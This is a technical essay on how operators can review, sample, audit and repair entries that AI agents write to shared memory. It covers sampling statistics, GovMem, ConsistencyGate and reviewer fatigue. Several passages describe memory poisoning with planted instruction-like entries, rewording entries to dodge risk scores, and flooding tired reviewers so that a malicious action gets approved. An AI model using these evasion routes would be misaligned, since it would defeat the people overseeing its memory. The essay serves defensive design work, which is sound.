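If agents write $W$ entries and retrieve each one $r$ times on average, checking entries when they are written requires $W$ decisions, and checking them at each use requires $W \times r$. Checking at use therefore requires fewer decisions only if the average entry is retrieved less than once.

Suppose agents make 1,000 writes in a day and later retrieve only 100 of those entries, three times each. At 20 seconds per check, checking every write would take 5.6 hours, while checking all 300 retrievals would take 1.7 hours. If agents retrieve the same 100 entries 30 times each, checking all 3,000 retrievals would take 16.7 hours.

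Small stores tend to be a lot of work to check at use because the software loads them in full every session. If a Hermes notes file has ten entries and the agent runs five sessions a day, checking at use would take 50 checks a day. Checking each entry when it is written would take 20 if the agent makes 20 writes a day. A weekly audit of the same file would take ten checks, but a full audit of a store with 5,000 entries would take almost 28 hours.

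The software could save the result of a check and repeat the check only when the evidence changes. It could recheck a Copilot fact when someone edits a cited file, so the number of checks would depend on edits rather than retrievals. There is no similar signal when a user's preference changes.

These counts matter less if software does the checking, and GitHub found that reading the cited lines added no significant delay. They matter much more when people do it, because a use-time request comes mid-task, when the agent needs an answer, while a staged write can wait until the evening.

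### How often agents use a bad entry before an audit removes it

Suppose that agents use a bad entry twice a day and someone audits the store every week. Each audit has a 60% chance of catching the entry, independent of earlier audits, and the agent wrote the entry just after an audit. If $u$ is the number of uses per day, $T$ the number of days between audits and $c$ the catch rate, the average number of uses before removal is

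$$\frac{uT}{c} = \frac{2 \times 7}{0.6} \approx 23$$

The average covers a wide range of outcomes:

| Audit that removes the entry | Share of such entries | Uses by then |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 14 |
| Second | 24% | 28 |
| Third | 9.6% | 42 |
| Fourth or later | 6.4% | 56 or more |

A write-time check with the same catch rate would stop 60% of bad entries before agents used them. Without a later check, agents would use each missed entry 730 times in a year, which averages 292 uses per bad entry when the caught ones are included. Adding weekly audits to the write-time check would reduce that average to about 9. Daily audits alone would reduce it to just over 3, but would take seven times as much work as weekly ones.

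Assuming that each audit is independent probably overstates how well repeated audits work. An entry that seemed fine the first time will probably seem fine again if the auditor has no new evidence. In the extreme case, the first weekly audit would remove 60% of bad entries and later audits would find none of the rest. An auditor who looks at new evidence each time, such as releases that have failed since the last audit, has a better chance of catching what earlier checks missed.

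Averaging also means treating every use as equally harmful. At two uses a day, the first comes within about half a day, well before any weekly audit. If that use sends a customer's data to the wrong person, preventing later uses doesn't help much.

### Tracing an entry through its version history

An auditor who finds a bad entry will want to know where it came from and what the memory contained before. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a version history for agents that developers run on Anthropic's platform. Each memory is a text document of up to 100 kilobytes, so one document can hold many entries. Unlike a dream, which leaves the original store unchanged, an ordinary write changes live memory. Each change adds a version to the history, and later writes can't alter that version.

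According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, each version records whether the memory was created, modified or deleted, and whether a person, an agent session or another program made the change. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* presents the log as a way to find which agent and session a memory came from.

To trace the deployment entry, the auditor would find the first version of the document that contains the sentence. That version gives the identifier of a session, whose record leads to the Friday conversation. The identifier doesn't name the person who started the session, so the auditor may have to look that up. It also doesn't show whether the sentence came from the user or from a web page the agent read in the same session, so the auditor would have to work that out from the session's log. The logs of later sessions list the files that agents read, so the auditor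 can also find out which releases the entry may have influenced.

The platform has no restore command, so to roll back, the auditor retrieves an earlier version and writes its text into the memory again. If the document has gained twenty good entries since that Friday, restoring the old text would delete all of them, so removing the one bad sentence would be better.

Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, and the most recent ones for longer. A document that rarely changes may still have its full history after six months. If agents edit a document every day, the version that introduced a bad sentence may be gone by the time someone investigates, unless the operator has exported the history. An operator can also redact an old version to remove a leaked password. The record of who wrote that version and when remains, but its text can no longer be restored.

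Anthropic advises operators to reduce the risk of planted instructions by giving agents read-only access to any store they don't need to change. The version history helps only after somebody suspects a problem.

### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a bad entry often corrects the agent's next answer. In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting a planted memory and rerunning the search fixed over 90% of the answers the memory had corrupted.

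But deleting an entry can't undo what the agent has already done, such as deploying an untested release or sending an email. An agent that loaded the entry at the start of a session may also keep using it until the session ends, which could take weeks for a Hermes chat in a messaging app.

Other entries can carry the same content. If the agent concluded from its first untested releases that "Untested releases work well for this team", that entry will remain after the first is deleted. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested a simple case by giving an agent an invented secret, having software copy it into a summary, and then deleting the original record. A single question recovered the secret in about two thirds of cases, while agents that hadn't received it never produced it. In a second experiment, memory held the parts of the secret in separate records along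 with a rule for combining them, and three models reconstructed it in 62–99% of cases.

When the software also deleted or rebuilt every summary that drew on the original record, recovery of the secrets fell to zero. This required a complete log of which entries came from which. In working agents, a model often rewrites what it has learned in its own words, and the link to the source is easy to lose. The secrets were short codes and the models were small, so the percentages don't apply to something like a mistaken belief about testing.

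*PACMI* (2026) proposes a less drastic approach, in which software follows the links from an outdated entry and changes the status of the entries that depend on it. This approach also relies on links that are already in the store, so an operator who wants this option has to record them when the agent writes each entry. Reconstructing them after an incident would be much harder.

Recovering a store after an attack involves a trade-off, since a broad deletion also destroys good memory. The formula behind Munirathinam's recovery score is

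$$\text{score} = \frac{2EU}{E+U} \times R$$

where $E$ is the share of planted material removed, $U$ the share of useful memory kept and $R$ the resistance to the planted material coming back. Doing nothing gives $E = 0$ and wiping the store gives $U = 0$, so both score zero. Deleting everything from untrusted sources, the best of the seven procedures, removed four of the five kinds of planted entry. The memorywire tool that does this can preview the deletions first and reverse them afterwards.

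Deleting entries from untrusted sources would not remove the deployment entry if the agent had misunderstood the user, because the user's messages are a trusted source. The operator could instead delete everything from that Friday's session, but would lose whatever else the agent learned that evening. *MemSecBench* (2026) found a similar difficulty in its repair tests. The agents removed the harmful content in 86.3% of the cases where an attack had succeeded and preserved the good memories in 62.5%, but did both in only 56.1%.

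### Provisional entries

An agent can also use a new entry for a limited time before it is confirmed. MemberJunction's *Agent In-Flight Memory Writes* (2026) describes this design for the agents on its software platform. If a user says they dislike blue charts, the agent stores this as a provisional entry that later sessions can use immediately. The entry expires after seven days unless a separate program, which runs about every 15 minutes, confirms it and removes the expiry date. The program can also merge the entry with an existing one or discard it.

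In this design, an unconfirmed entry can contain only preferences and background facts, not instructions, and can apply no more widely than the user, their company and that agent. These limits would help less against the deployment entry, which sounds like a background fact but works like an instruction.

When a provisional entry conflicts with an older one, MemberJunction's agent follows the provisional one, because a user who has just changed their mind expects the agent to notice. MemberJunction acknowledges that an unchecked entry therefore briefly outranks checked ones. In an early version, when a user said never to use pie charts, the software mistook this for a repeat of an older note with the opposite instruction and reinforced the older note.

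In MemberJunction's design, software confirms the entries. If a person had to confirm each entry within seven days instead, a bad entry that agents use twice a day would be used at most 14 times before it expired or someone reviewed it. This limit wouldn't apply if the reviewer wrongly confirmed the entry, because it would then stay in memory. If the reviewer were away for a week, good entries awaiting confirmation would expire along with bad ones.

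## Should limited review time go to a random sample or to the riskiest entries?

People may not have time to check every entry, whether they do it before or after storage. If each entry takes 20 seconds, a reviewer with 33 minutes can read only 100 of the 1,000 entries the fifty agents write each day, so the operator has to choose which 100.

A reviewer may have time to check only 100 of 1,000 entries. The software can pick those 100 at random, so that every entry has the same chance of review, or it can use triage, which ranks the entries by how risky they look and sends the reviewer the top 100. A random sample lets the operator estimate how many bad entries exist, while triage is meant to find as many of them as possible. If a reviewer who misses nothing finds 10 bad entries among the 100 riskiest, the other 900 could contain none or 90. If the same reviewer finds 10 in a random 100, the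 best estimate for the whole 1,000 is about 100.

Vets face this choice when they test animals for disease. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives separate methods for estimating how common a disease is and for detecting whether it is present at all. The risk-based methods need an estimate of how much riskier some groups of animals are than others. Nobody has such figures for a new memory store, so an operator may have to start with random samples to learn which kinds of entries to rank as risky.

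### What a random sample is likely to find

Suppose that 5 of the 1,000 entries are bad. Let $N$ be the number of entries (not agents, as it was earlier), $b$ the number of bad ones and $n$ the number that the software samples. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad entry is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-b}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

where $\binom{N}{n}$ is the number of ways to choose $n$ entries from $N$. The fraction is therefore the share of all possible samples that contain no bad entry. For a sample of 100, $P$ is about 41%, so on most days even a perfect reviewer would have nothing to catch.

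Real reviewers also miss some of the bad entries they see. Brunner (2020), in *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals*, gives a formula that allows for this, in work on screening shipments of salamanders for a deadly fungus. With the catch rate $c$ in place of the accuracy of a swab, and assuming no false alarms, the chance of catching at least one bad entry is

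$$P_c = 1 - \sum_{y=0}^{b} \frac{\binom{b}{y}\binom{N-b}{n-y}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,(1-c)^y$$

Each term in the sum is the chance that the sample contains exactly $y$ bad entries, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer misses all of them. If the reviewer catches half of the bad entries they see, $P_c$ is about 23%.

Reviewers need a very large sample to have a high chance of finding something rare. In Brunner's example, 3 of 100 salamanders carry the fungus and a swab detects 80% of infections. An inspector must swab 79 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one infection. For the same chance of finding at least one of 5 bad entries among 1,000, a reviewer would have to read about 450 entries if they caught every bad one they read, and about 900 if they caught half.

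A good ranking does much better. The table assumes that the software puts 4 of the 5 bad entries in the top 100 and that the reviewer catches half of what they see:

| | Random 100 | Top-ranked 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad entries the reviewer sees, on average | 0.5 | 4 |
| Bad entries the reviewer catches, on average | 0.25 | 2 |
| Chance of catching at least one | 23% | 94% |

Reviewing the 100 top-ranked entries each day finds eight times as many bad entries as reviewing 100 at random, but the table's figure of 4 bad entries in the top 100 is an assumption. If the top 100 contained only half a bad entry a day on average, reviewing them would find no more than a random sample.

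### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that the reviewer reads a random 100 entries and rejects none. If a share $h$ of all entries is bad and the reviewer misses nothing, the chance of this result is $(1-h)^{100}$, which drops below 5% once $h$ is above about 3%. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the entries are bad. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside*, give the exact limit as

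$$h_{\max} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. For samples of more than about 30, this is close to $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Three percent of 1,000 entries is 30, so a clean sample is compatible with 30 bad entries, six times as many as the example contains. Carter and Woolson warn medical researchers against taking a result of zero as proof of safety. In their example, 7 patients receive a treatment meant to protect their hearing during chemotherapy, and none has hearing loss. The researchers can be 90% confident only that the rate of hearing loss is below 31%.

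The rule of three also assumes that the reviewer notices every bad entry in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising studies of medical treatments, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when they report none. A reviewer with catch rate $c$ correctly rejects only a share $ch$ of the sampled entries, so the limit becomes

$$h_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{cn}$$

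With a catch rate of 50%, a clean sample of 100 limits the bad share to about 6%. With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the limit is about 22%. A careless reviewer is more likely to produce a clean sample, so a clean sample from that reviewer is weaker evidence that few entries are bad. To use the formula, an operator needs to measure $c$ separately, for example by seeding the queue with known bad entries that are never stored.

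If the reviewer does reject some entries, the operator has to allow for good entries rejected by mistake as well. Let $r$ be the share of the sample that the reviewer rejects and $f$ the share of harmless entries they reject. The estimated bad share is then

$$h = \frac{r-f}{c-f}$$

If the reviewer rejects 6 of the 100 entries, catches half of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones, the estimated share of bad entries is about 8%.

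A sample of 100 entries gives only a rough estimate. Stevenson calculates that a vet would have to test 545 cattle to measure an infection rate of around 15% to within 3 percentage points. By the same formula, an operator would have to review about 4,700 entries to measure a share of bad entries of around 2% to within 0.4 percentage points. At 100 entries a day, that would take 47 days, and the agents might change in that time.

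Bad entries may also come in groups, because an agent that misunderstands one conversation can write several entries based on the mistake. Reading ten entries from one session then reveals less than reading one entry from each of ten. Stevenson measures the loss with the design effect,

$$D = 1 + (k-1)\rho$$

where $k$ is the number of entries sampled from each session and $\rho$ measures how alike entries from the same session are (0 if they are no more alike than entries from different sessions, 1 if they are identical). Suppose that the operator picks 10 sessions and samples 10 entries from each, and that $\rho$ is 0.2. Then $D$ is 2.8, and the 100 entries are worth only about 36 independent ones. If none is bad, the limit is about 8% instead of 3%. Drawing single entries from across all sessions avoids most of this loss.

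### GovMem

Software may be able to rank entries well, since Anthropic's classifier caught far more planted commands than the testers did. The closest test on memory is in *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026), which studies groups of agents that turn their experience into shared memory. A lesson that five agents report can still be unsafe to store, because all five may have copied the same outdated note.

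The GovMem system first groups similar reports into one candidate entry. It then estimates how much independent evidence supports the candidate, so reports that share a source, prompt or tool don't count separately. It also searches for evidence against the candidate and checks where the lesson applies, such as in one project or one version of a program. Finally, it promotes the candidate (stores it automatically), rejects it, or sends it to a person.

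Qi and colleagues tested this on 120 candidates from 79 records of agents' work and some reports, all from their own project. People had labelled 67 safe to store automatically. The other 53 were either wrong or needed more evidence. The false promotion rate is the share of automatically stored candidates that weren't safe. Some counts in the table are calculated from the rates that Qi and colleagues report.

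| Policy | Stored automatically | Of those, not safe | False promotion | Sent to a person | Safe candidates stored automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 120 | 53 | 44.2% | 0 | 67 of 67 |
| Count each source once | 110 | 44 | 40.0% | 0 | 66 of 67 |
| Check source and scope | 105 | 39 | 37.1% | 5 (4.2%) | 66 of 67 |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 | 3.2% | 83 (69.2%) | 30 of 67 |
| Review all correlated evidence | 61 | 2 | 3.3% | 59 (49.2%) | 59 of 67 |
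| Language model as judge (GPT-5.5) | 72 | 7 | 9.7% | 45 (37.5%) | 65 of 67 |

GovMem stored only one unsafe candidate, but it sent more than two thirds of candidates to a person. A much simpler rule did almost as well with 24 fewer reviews. It sends a person every candidate whose evidence isn't clearly independent and checks only the source and scope of the rest. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that GovMem doesn't beat the simpler rule, but suggest that it may still suit operators who want detailed records of the evidence. The language model needed the least review but stored seven unsafe candidates.

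False promotion counts only what the software stores, so it leaves out the reviewer's mistakes. Based on the figures above, the review queue would contain 46 unsafe candidates with GovMem, 51 with the simple rule and 43 with the language model. If the reviewer caught half of them, the total stored would be about 24, 28 and 29 respectively. The three policies would then differ much less in safety than in review time. At 2 minutes per candidate, review would take 2.8 hours with GovMem, 2 hours with the simple rule and 1.5 hours with the language model.

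The results are also uncertain because the sample is small. On the 35 candidates Qi and colleagues set aside for testing, GovMem's false promotion rate was 11.1%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 37.5%. In a synthetic test, GovMem reduced false promotion from 59.7% to 4.0% while sending only 15.1% of candidates to a person, but they designed that test around the signals GovMem looks for.

### When outside candidates looked safe

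Qi and colleagues then selected 133 candidates for close review from public records of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Of these, 11 had passed an automatic verification check, 72 had warning signs but GovMem's rule would have stored them anyway, and 50 were borderline.

None of the 133 turned out to be safe for automatic storage. In the final labels, 114 were rejected and 19 needed further review. The rejected ones included all 11 that had passed the verification check. The software had usually treated something else as proof, such as routine output from a testing program, a list of files or the agent's own account of its debugging.

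Two people labelled all 133 candidates before settling on the final labels, and they chose the same label for 78 of them (58.6%). Their agreement was 0.208 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of their disagreements were about whether to reject a suspicious candidate or investigate it further, and they never both called the same candidate safe, so they agreed on what to keep out of memory more often than they agreed on the exact label. But an operator who used such labels to estimate the share of bad entries would get different estimates from different reviewers.

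This result also shows why a selected sample can't be used to estimate a rate. Qi and colleagues chose the 133 candidates from a pool of 361 because they were likely to cause trouble. A random 133 might have included some good entries, so it would be wrong to apply the rule of three and conclude that at most about 2% of candidates from these agents are safe to store.

### ConsistencyGate

GovMem looks at where the evidence comes from. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, check whether the evidence supports the entry. Their software gives a language model a proposed fact $m$ and the source text $x$, and asks how strongly the text supports the fact on a scale from 0 to 1. It asks $K$ times and averages the scores:

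$$\hat{p}(m \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

The fact goes into memory only if the average reaches a threshold. Zhang and Li recommend five questions and a threshold of 0.7.

They tested it on sets in which half the facts contained a planted error. For example, they changed "Caroline moved from Sweden 4 years ago" to say Germany. Two of the sets used existing collections of long conversations and one was synthetic. These are the results for their main model, Qwen2.5-32B:

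| Test set | Wrong facts among those stored | Correct facts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic texts | 1.2% | 0% |
| Conversations built around personal facts (MSC) | 36.7% | 7% |
| Long conversations (LoCoMo) | 34.1% | 42% |

Without the gate, 50% of the stored facts would have been wrong in each set. Three other models did better on the LoCoMo conversations, where 19% to 30% of the facts they stored were wrong, but they still rejected 32% to 48% of the correct facts. The synthetic set was easy because its texts were short and clear, and some of the planted errors ended with a clause that marked them as incorrect.

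The gate had trouble when support for a fact was indirect or spread over several parts of a conversation. It rejected the true statement that a man named Calvin had gone to a car show with his father, because the relevant record was mainly about something else. It accepted the false statement that two people had attended a dance class together, because one of them had attended a class. The researchers had also put the correct version of each fact in memory before the test, which a working agent often wouldn't have.

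Asking more times helped little. On the synthetic set, asking ten questions instead of one raised the share of stored facts that were correct by at most one or two percentage points. Ten answers from one model are not independent evidence, just as five agents repeating one note are not.

An operator could use the gate for triage, sending the facts it rejects to a person instead of discarding them. Zhang and Li's figures imply that the gate rejected about 70% of the planted errors in the LoCoMo conversations and about 46% in the MSC ones. If 5 of 1,000 entries were bad, the gate would send a reviewer about 420 entries at the LoCoMo rates, including 3 or 4 bad ones, while a random 420 would contain about 2. At the MSC rates, it would send about 75 entries, including 2 bad ones, compared with 0.4 in a random 75. By this estimate, the gate would find between 1.7 and 6 times as many bad entries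 as a random sample of the same size. Deleting the rejected entries without review would discard more than 400 good entries a day at the LoCoMo rates.

These projections assume that natural errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. Zhang and Li tested no human reviewers, so it is unclear how well people would judge the entries the gate sent them. But the software is fast enough to check 1,000 entries in about six minutes, since five questions took at most 0.37 seconds per fact.

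### What a ranking can miss

A ranking can find only the kinds of risk that its rules or training examples cover. Software that gives high scores to entries mentioning tests, passwords or permissions would put "The user has approved deployments without tests" near the top. It would put "The checkout form is now on the home page" near the bottom, although that entry becomes dangerous if the memory store already contains one allowing home-page corrections to go out untested.

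Signs of safety can also be misleading. If reviewers had ranked entries using the verification check in Qi and colleagues' study as a sign of safety, all 11 of those unsafe candidates would have been at the bottom, where a reviewer with limited time would never have read them.

Writers can adapt to rules they know. If an attacker learns that the software looks for the word "tests", they can plant "The user wants corrections released immediately" instead. An agent that reads the reviewer's reasons for past rejections might learn which wording gets through and make a similar change without intending to deceive. Neither GovMem nor ConsistencyGate tested a writer who adapted this way, so the size of the problem is unknown.

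An attacker can't word an entry to avoid random sampling, but random sampling alone offers little protection. If the software samples 10% of entries and the reviewer catches half of the bad ones, a planted entry gets through 95% of the time. An attacker who plants ten different entries still has a 60% chance that the reviewer catches none of them.

### Sampling the entries that rank low

An operator can do both by giving most of the review time to the entries ranked riskiest and the rest to a random sample of the others. Pinterest screens content in a similar way. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores images and text for one kind of low-quality content after simpler software handles the easy cases. Items that score above a threshold go to human reviewers. The others pass automatically, but people audit a sample of them.

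When this model replaced an older one, the share of items that passed without review rose from 20% to 42%. Pinterest estimates that the new model misses 13% of bad items, slightly fewer than the old one. It needs the audit to estimate this because reviewers would otherwise never see the items that passed.

The estimate gives each checked item a weight of $1/q_i$, where $q_i$ is the chance that a person would check it. If people audit one passed item in 50, each bad item they find there stands for 50. The estimated share of bad items that the ranking misses is

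$$\text{missed share} = \frac{\sum_{\text{bad items found in the audit}} 1/q_i}{\sum_{\text{all bad items found}} 1/q_i}$$

For this to work, the software has to record why a person saw each item and how likely they were to see it. Gao and colleagues also limit very large weights, because a single item could otherwise dominate the result.

A ranking model can get worse with retraining if reviewers don't also see a sample of entries from below the threshold. They mostly see entries the model scores as risky, so their decisions reveal little about the bad entries it misses. In one test, Gao and colleagues retrained a model with an emphasis on its past errors. When it passed the lower-scoring half of the items, it missed 72% of the bad ones, compared with 16% for a version retrained on a representative random sample. They attribute this failure to the distorted set of labels. Over six months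 of data, the best results came from a mix of representative, borderline and recent examples, with limits on how far the mix could differ from normal traffic.

For memory, the operator could spend 80 of the 100 daily reviews on the top of the ranking and 20 on a random draw from the other 920 entries. If the 4 bad entries in the top 100 are spread evenly, the reviewer would catch about 1.6 a day instead of 2. In return, the operator would get a warning when the ranking fails badly:

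| Bad share of the 920 low-ranked entries | Bad entries below the cut each day | Average time until the reviewer catches one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46 | 2 days |
| 1% | 9 | 10 days |
| 0.2% | 2 | 50 days |

The table again assumes a catch rate of 50%. If the ranking misses a common kind of bad entry, the reviewer will probably find an example within days, but the sample is too small to measure rare misses quickly. In the example, about 36% of the bad entries fall below the top 80. After 20 working days, the reviewer would have caught about 32 bad entries at the top and probably none or one in the random sample. Each low-ranked entry in the sample represents 46, so the operator would estimate that the ranking misses 59% of bad entries after one catch and 0% after none. The operator would need many months of samples for a good estimate, and would have to start again after any major change to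 the ranking.

The software should mix the randomly chosen entries into the queue without marking them. If reviewers knew which entries the software had rated low-risk, they would probably read those less carefully and catch fewer of the bad ones. The random sample would then understate how many bad entries the ranking misses.

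## Which entries should wait for approval, and which can be batched or sampled?

A ranking puts entries in order, but the operator still has to decide how far down the list a person should read, and which entries must wait until someone has read them. The earlier test of whether a request is worth reading can guide both choices once it includes the cost of delay. Making an entry wait for individual approval is worthwhile if

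$$p \times c \times L > k + w$$

where $p$ is the chance that this particular entry is bad and $w$ is the cost of the delay. As before, $c$ is the catch rate, $L$ the harm that a rejection would prevent and $k$ the cost of the review. All the costs have to be in the same unit, such as hours of work. These invented figures show how the rule separates three entries:

| Proposed entry | $p$ | $c$ | $L$ | Expected saving | Review and delay |
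|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The user has approved deployments without tests" | 5% | 50% | 20 hours | 30 minutes | 2 minutes |
| "The log files are in this folder" | 10% | 10% | 15 minutes | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
| "User prefers DD/MM/YYYY" | 5% | 90% | 2 minutes | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |

The log-file entry is the most likely to be wrong, but a reviewer who doesn't open the folder is unlikely to notice. A fuller version of the rule would add the loss from rejecting good entries to the right-hand side. That loss is $(1-p)fV$, where $f$ is again the share of good entries that the reviewer rejects and $V$ is the value of a good entry.

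### Which quantities an operator can know

Software can time the reviews, so $k$ is easy to measure. Delaying a staged write often does little harm, but while an entry about a server's new port number waits for approval, a connection may fail every hour.

The other three quantities are rarely known. Random samples and known bad entries in the queue can give rough estimates of $p$ and $c$. But planted entries are usually too rare to appear in a sample, and $c$ changes with how many entries the reviewer has to read.

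The harm $L$ is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how agents use the entry. *MAP-Graph* (2026) describes a shared memory that requires more trust for riskier uses. An agent can give an answer only if at least one supporting entry has a trust score of 0.30 or higher, and a high-risk action requires 0.85. A reviewer who sees an entry before it is stored doesn't know how agents will use it, so it is safer to assume the most harmful use that is reasonably likely.

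A rough scale may be more practical than an estimate in hours. Anthropic had a model grade harm in coding sessions from 0 to 10. A score of 0 meant an action the user could fully reverse, such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

Ranking entries by $p$ and $L$ without considering $c$ can waste a lot of attention. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could continue with a task, hand it to a more capable helper or give up. Among situations with a high predicted risk of failure, handing over was best in 46% and giving up was best in 48%, because the helper couldn't rescue those tasks either. On 300 new tasks, software trained on the results of handing over handed tasks over less often than software that reacted to risk (35% compared with 48%), and more of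 its tasks succeeded (45% compared with 37%). The helpers weren't human reviewers, but the same reasoning applies to a risky entry that the reviewer has no means of checking.

The rule also treats entries separately, although one bad entry can lead to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the share of an agent's actions that should go ahead without review when errors spread:

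$$a^* = \frac{k - x}{2\beta x}$$

Here $x$ is the expected harm from one unreviewed action and $\beta$ measures how strongly errors build on each other. With $\beta = 1.5$ and $x$ at 30% of the review cost, $a^*$ is 0.78, so a person should review about a fifth of the actions, even though the cost of each review exceeds the expected harm from that action alone. This is a reason to sample low-risk entries instead of ignoring them. But the formula assumes that review makes an action safe and that reviewers never tire, so it probably overstates the benefit.

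### A treatment for each type of entry

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that human decisions about agents' actions reflect the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, and lists batch review as one option. The table below takes a similar approach in applying the decision rule to memory. It is a proposal that no experiment has tested as a whole.

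| Type of entry | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords, access keys and other secrets | Block | Memory doesn't need them, and software can recognise many of them |
| Permissions and standing instructions | Individual approval, with the user's own message on the screen | One entry can affect many later actions |
| New or changed payment and contact details | Individual approval, after a check with a source the user already trusts | One payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover, and a false account number looks like a real one |
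| Claims about what the user decided | Hold for a daily digest, with the original message | The user can judge them quickly while the conversation is fresh |
| Project facts that software can check | Store, have software check them at use, and review a random sample | Opening the cited file is more reliable than asking a person who hasn't seen it |
| Style preferences | Store, and list in a weekly digest | The user will see most mistakes in the agent's work and can easily correct them |
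| Temporary notes | Don't store, or delete automatically after a day | Review would often cost more than the note is worth |

If an entry fits two rows, the stricter treatment should apply. For example, "The user decided that deployments don't need tests" records a decision, but it also gives the agent permission to skip tests. An instruction that only adds a safeguard could go in the digest, because a mistaken safeguard mostly wastes time.

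Deleting an entry should get the same level of review as adding it, and safeguards such as "Run the tests before every deployment" should not expire automatically.

Nous Research tells Hermes not to save temporary file paths or details of one-off debugging, so some notes never come up for approval. For stored notes, *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) describes a search that leaves out entries that are past their validity period, too stale, or still in need of review. Expired notes then stop influencing the agent even if nobody has deleted them.

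The order in which software applies the rules also matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes approval gates that first block what is forbidden, then accept what is low-risk and send everything else to a person. If the software accepted style preferences before checking for secrets, it would store "The user likes to log in with the password…" as a preference. Anthropic's auto mode has a similar first step for commands. Its classifier is designed never to approve a category of actions that includes sending secrets outside the company, so users have to leave auto mode or run those commands themselves.

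### When reading more catches little more

Suppose an agent proposes 100 entries and the 10 riskiest include 80% of the bad ones. The reviewer's catch rate starts at 17%, falls steadily to 5% over the first 50 decisions and then stays there. These rates come from Anthropic's testers, who were approving commands in different sessions, so the example is an illustration, not a forecast for memory.

| What the reviewer reads | Bad entries caught | Time at 20 seconds each |
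|---|---|---|
| The riskiest 10 only | 13% | 3 minutes |
| All 100 in random order | 8% | 33 minutes |
| All 100, riskiest first | 14% | 33 minutes |

The catch rate averages about 16% over the first 10 decisions, but only 8% over all 100. Reading only the riskiest 10 entries, which contain 80% of the bad ones, therefore catches about 13% of all bad entries. Reading all 100 in random order takes ten times as long and catches fewer of them.

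If the reviewer starts with the 10 riskiest entries in a list of 100, reading the other 90 raises the share of bad entries caught by less than 1.5 percentage points. If each list contains one bad entry on average, reading the top 10 takes about 26 minutes for each bad entry caught, and reading the rest takes about 35 hours for each additional one. Under the decision rule, those 90 entries are worth reviewing individually only if a bad one would do more harm than losing 35 hours of the reviewer's time.

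This result depends on the ranking and on how much the reviewer's attention falls. Reading the top 10 does better than a full review in random order only if those 10 include at least half of the bad entries. If the catch rate stayed at 17%, reading all 100 would catch 17% of the bad entries and reading the top 10 would catch under 14%. Even in the best row of the table, 86% of bad entries get through, so an operator with such a reviewer would gain more from showing better evidence on the screen than from improving the order.

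Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found a similar pattern in a simulation with 125 agent actions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each additional review, to a minimum of 20%. When the decline began after 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let through 42%. When it began after 50, full review let through 39% of the dangerous actions, and the best setting, which sent 72% of actions to the reviewer, let through 22%.

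Turan assumed this decline and didn't measure it in people, so the simulation shows what would follow if reviewers tired in this way. The assumption affects which policy is best. When Turan ignored tiredness and counted a missed action of the most dangerous kind as 50 times worse than a needless request, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to ask about almost everything.

An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by adding harmless requests. In Turan's simulation, adding 50 requests gave a malicious action a 40% chance of approval when the software sent most routine actions for review. When the software sent about a quarter of routine actions, the chance stayed at zero until the attacker had added about 100 requests.

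### Risk signals in practice

Forcepoint, a security company, has proposed a risk score for memory entries. The score, described in Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, adds 30 points for phrases meant to have a lasting effect, such as "from now on", and 30 for a contact, supplier or web domain new to the organisation. A change to a sensitive subject such as banking details adds 20. Contradicting an existing entry adds 40, and the software holds the new entry until the user confirms it. The score also takes the source into account, and an unknown web page is high-risk.

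Under these rules, the deployment entry would get 40 points if the software detected that it contradicts "Run the tests before every deployment". Otherwise it might get none, because its wording doesn't suggest anything permanent and deployments aren't among the sensitive subjects Faizan lists.

Faizan's demonstration script uses a simpler score. It adds 25 points for each of four word patterns and 25 if the user hasn't confirmed the entry, and it treats 50 points as risky. Among unconfirmed entries, it would flag "The user has approved deployments without tests" because of the word "approved", but would give "The user is happy to deploy without tests" only 25 points. It would also flag "The support rota starts on Monday" because of the word "support". The script is only a proof of concept, and Faizan reports no tests of either score. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into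 'remembering' fake facts* says that scoring makes planting entries harder but doesn't change what an agent treats as true once a planted entry gets through.

*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a risk score with eight signals. An entry's origin and its route between agents make up 44% of the total, and the other signals include instructions and claims that the entry has already been verified. The software rejects entries that contain secrets, quarantines other high-risk ones, adds a warning to borderline ones and stores the rest. It blocks entries from being shared at a lower score (0.34) than it quarantines new ones (0.50), which makes sense because a shared entry can mislead more agents.

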